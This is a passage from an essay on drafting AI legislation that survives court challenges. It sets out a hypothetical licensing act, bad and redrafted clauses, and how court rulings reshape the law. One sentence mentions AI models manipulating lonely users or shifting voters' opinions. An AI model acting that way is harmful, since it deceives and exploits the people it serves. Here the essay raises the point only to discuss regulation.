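Governments can also exclude AI oversight from investor-state arbitration. The CPTPP trade agreement already lets its members do this for tobacco control. A similar clause for AI would have to define oversight carefully, or a government could use the term for any seizure of a data centre. Other countries would have to agree and might want something in return. Existing treaties would remain a problem for years, since many protect old investments for a decade or more after a country withdraws.

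### A short law, before and after

The first draft below is for an imaginary act of Congress with a licence, a public report and a levy.

| Clause | Bad draft | Developer's claim | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The Commerce Secretary may refuse any model that is unsafe, biased or against the public interest | Prior restraint; viewpoint discrimination; vagueness | A new model above a set compute threshold needs a licence. The agency must grant it if the developer meets listed security standards and the model stays below published limits in tests for help with weapons or major cyberattacks. The agency may adjust the threshold and must ignore the model's opinions |
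| Licence condition | The developer gives a tenth of its computing time to universities and does not disparage the agency | Taking; unconstitutional condition | The developer lets inspectors see its security arrangements and test records |
| Report | The developer publishes all its methods and explains how its model harms society | Taking of trade secrets; compelled opinion | The developer publishes which tests it ran, who ran them and the results. It sends the methods to the agency in confidence. The duty covers tests run after the act passes |
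| Levy | Chatbots with over 100 million users pay 5% of all revenue since 2023, in cash or shares; news companies are exempt | Singling out speakers; content-based exemption; retroactivity | All AI services pay 2% of annual US revenue above $50 million, in cash, from the next tax year. Refunds carry interest |
| Courts | No court may review a refusal | Denial of due process; prior restraint | The agency decides within 30 days and must justify a refusal. One named court hears any appeal within another 30 days, and the refusal stays in force meanwhile |
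| Partial failure | Nothing | One defect brings down the whole act | Each clause, and each test in the licence clause, stands alone |

A developer might submit a model that passes every weapons test but often produces criticism of the president. Under the bad draft, the Secretary could refuse the licence by calling the model biased, and the developer could not contest the refusal in court without first challenging the ban on judicial review. Under the redraft, the agency would have to grant the licence unless it could point to a failed test or a security fault. A developer whose model failed a weapons test could not release it during the appeal, so it would gain nothing by prolonging the case.

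The weapons test is still the redraft's weakest part. It would probably face strict review, so Congress would need findings on how much current models help people build weapons and why milder measures would not work. The security standards are easier to defend in court because they concern theft, not expression. Each test therefore stands alone, so that if judges rejected one, the agency could still require developers to secure their model weights.

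Almost every row of the redraft also has a drawback for the government. To decide within thirty days, the agency would have to start testing before training ended. It would have to prove its case even when the science was uncertain. The public would learn the test results but could not judge the methods, and older tests would stay secret.

### Is a law that survives worth having?

One objection is that this kind of caution produces laws too weak to matter. The redraft would not cover a model that manipulates lonely users or gradually changes voters' opinions, and a legislature worried about those harms would rightly find it inadequate. Surviving every lawsuit is therefore a poor goal. When the possible harm is serious, legislators should sometimes accept a substantial risk of losing in court, but put the risky rule in a separate clause so that the rest of the law doesn't depend on it.

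Severability doesn't remove all the risk, because a lost case can damage other laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute may create a precedent that makes better statutes harder to defend. A state that wants to test a new kind of rule should therefore start with a narrow version backed by strong evidence, such as a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed doctors, before it tries to regulate manipulation in general.

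The opposite objection is that a law nobody can defeat in court removes a check on abuse. This is a serious problem if drafters protect the law by keeping companies out of court, as the bad draft does, but much less so if they write a law that gives companies few good arguments against it. Under the redraft, a developer would have few winning claims as long as the agency followed the tests, but could easily win if an official refused a model because of its politics. That limit would do little to hinder a government that intends to behave well.

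No law can stop all abuse. An official can hint that an application will go faster if the chatbot becomes more polite about the president, and the developer may give in, leaving nothing for a judge to review. The EFF and its partners fear this kind of pressure from the FTC's proposal. Congress could make such pressure riskier for officials by requiring the agency to record every contact with an applicant and publish the records after the decision, with trade secrets removed. A developer that wanted to sue would then have evidence, though it might still prefer a quick licence to a lawsuit.

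### When judges change the rules

American courts have changed much of the law that drafters must work within in just a few years. *Loper Bright* made vague grants of power to agencies riskier in 2024, *Paxton* made age checks easier to defend in 2025, and *Chiles* made rules on professional advice harder to defend in 2026. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a dissent quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*, feared that treatments consisting of speech might become "effectively unregulatable", even through licensing. If she is right, states may struggle to set standards for AI therapists as well as human ones.

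Changes can also come from cases that have nothing to do with technology. Sokhansanj and Arnold trace much of the uncertainty about AI disclosure laws to *NIFLA*, a decision about abortion notices that judges later applied to chemical warnings. Some judges and companies now want to limit the lenient *Zauderer* test to misleading advertising. If they succeed, a factual reporting requirement that looks safe today would have to meet a stricter test, even if the statute stayed the same.

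A legislature can prepare for some court defeats by writing a fallback into the law. For example, the redrafted act could require developers to send the same facts to the agency if a court blocks the public report. It could also give several independent reasons for each duty, so that no duty depends on a single judicial test, and require Congress to reconsider the act every three years. But legislators can write fallbacks only for the defeats they foresee. After an unexpected ruling, the government needs enough votes to pass a new law, and by then developers may be better organised to oppose it.
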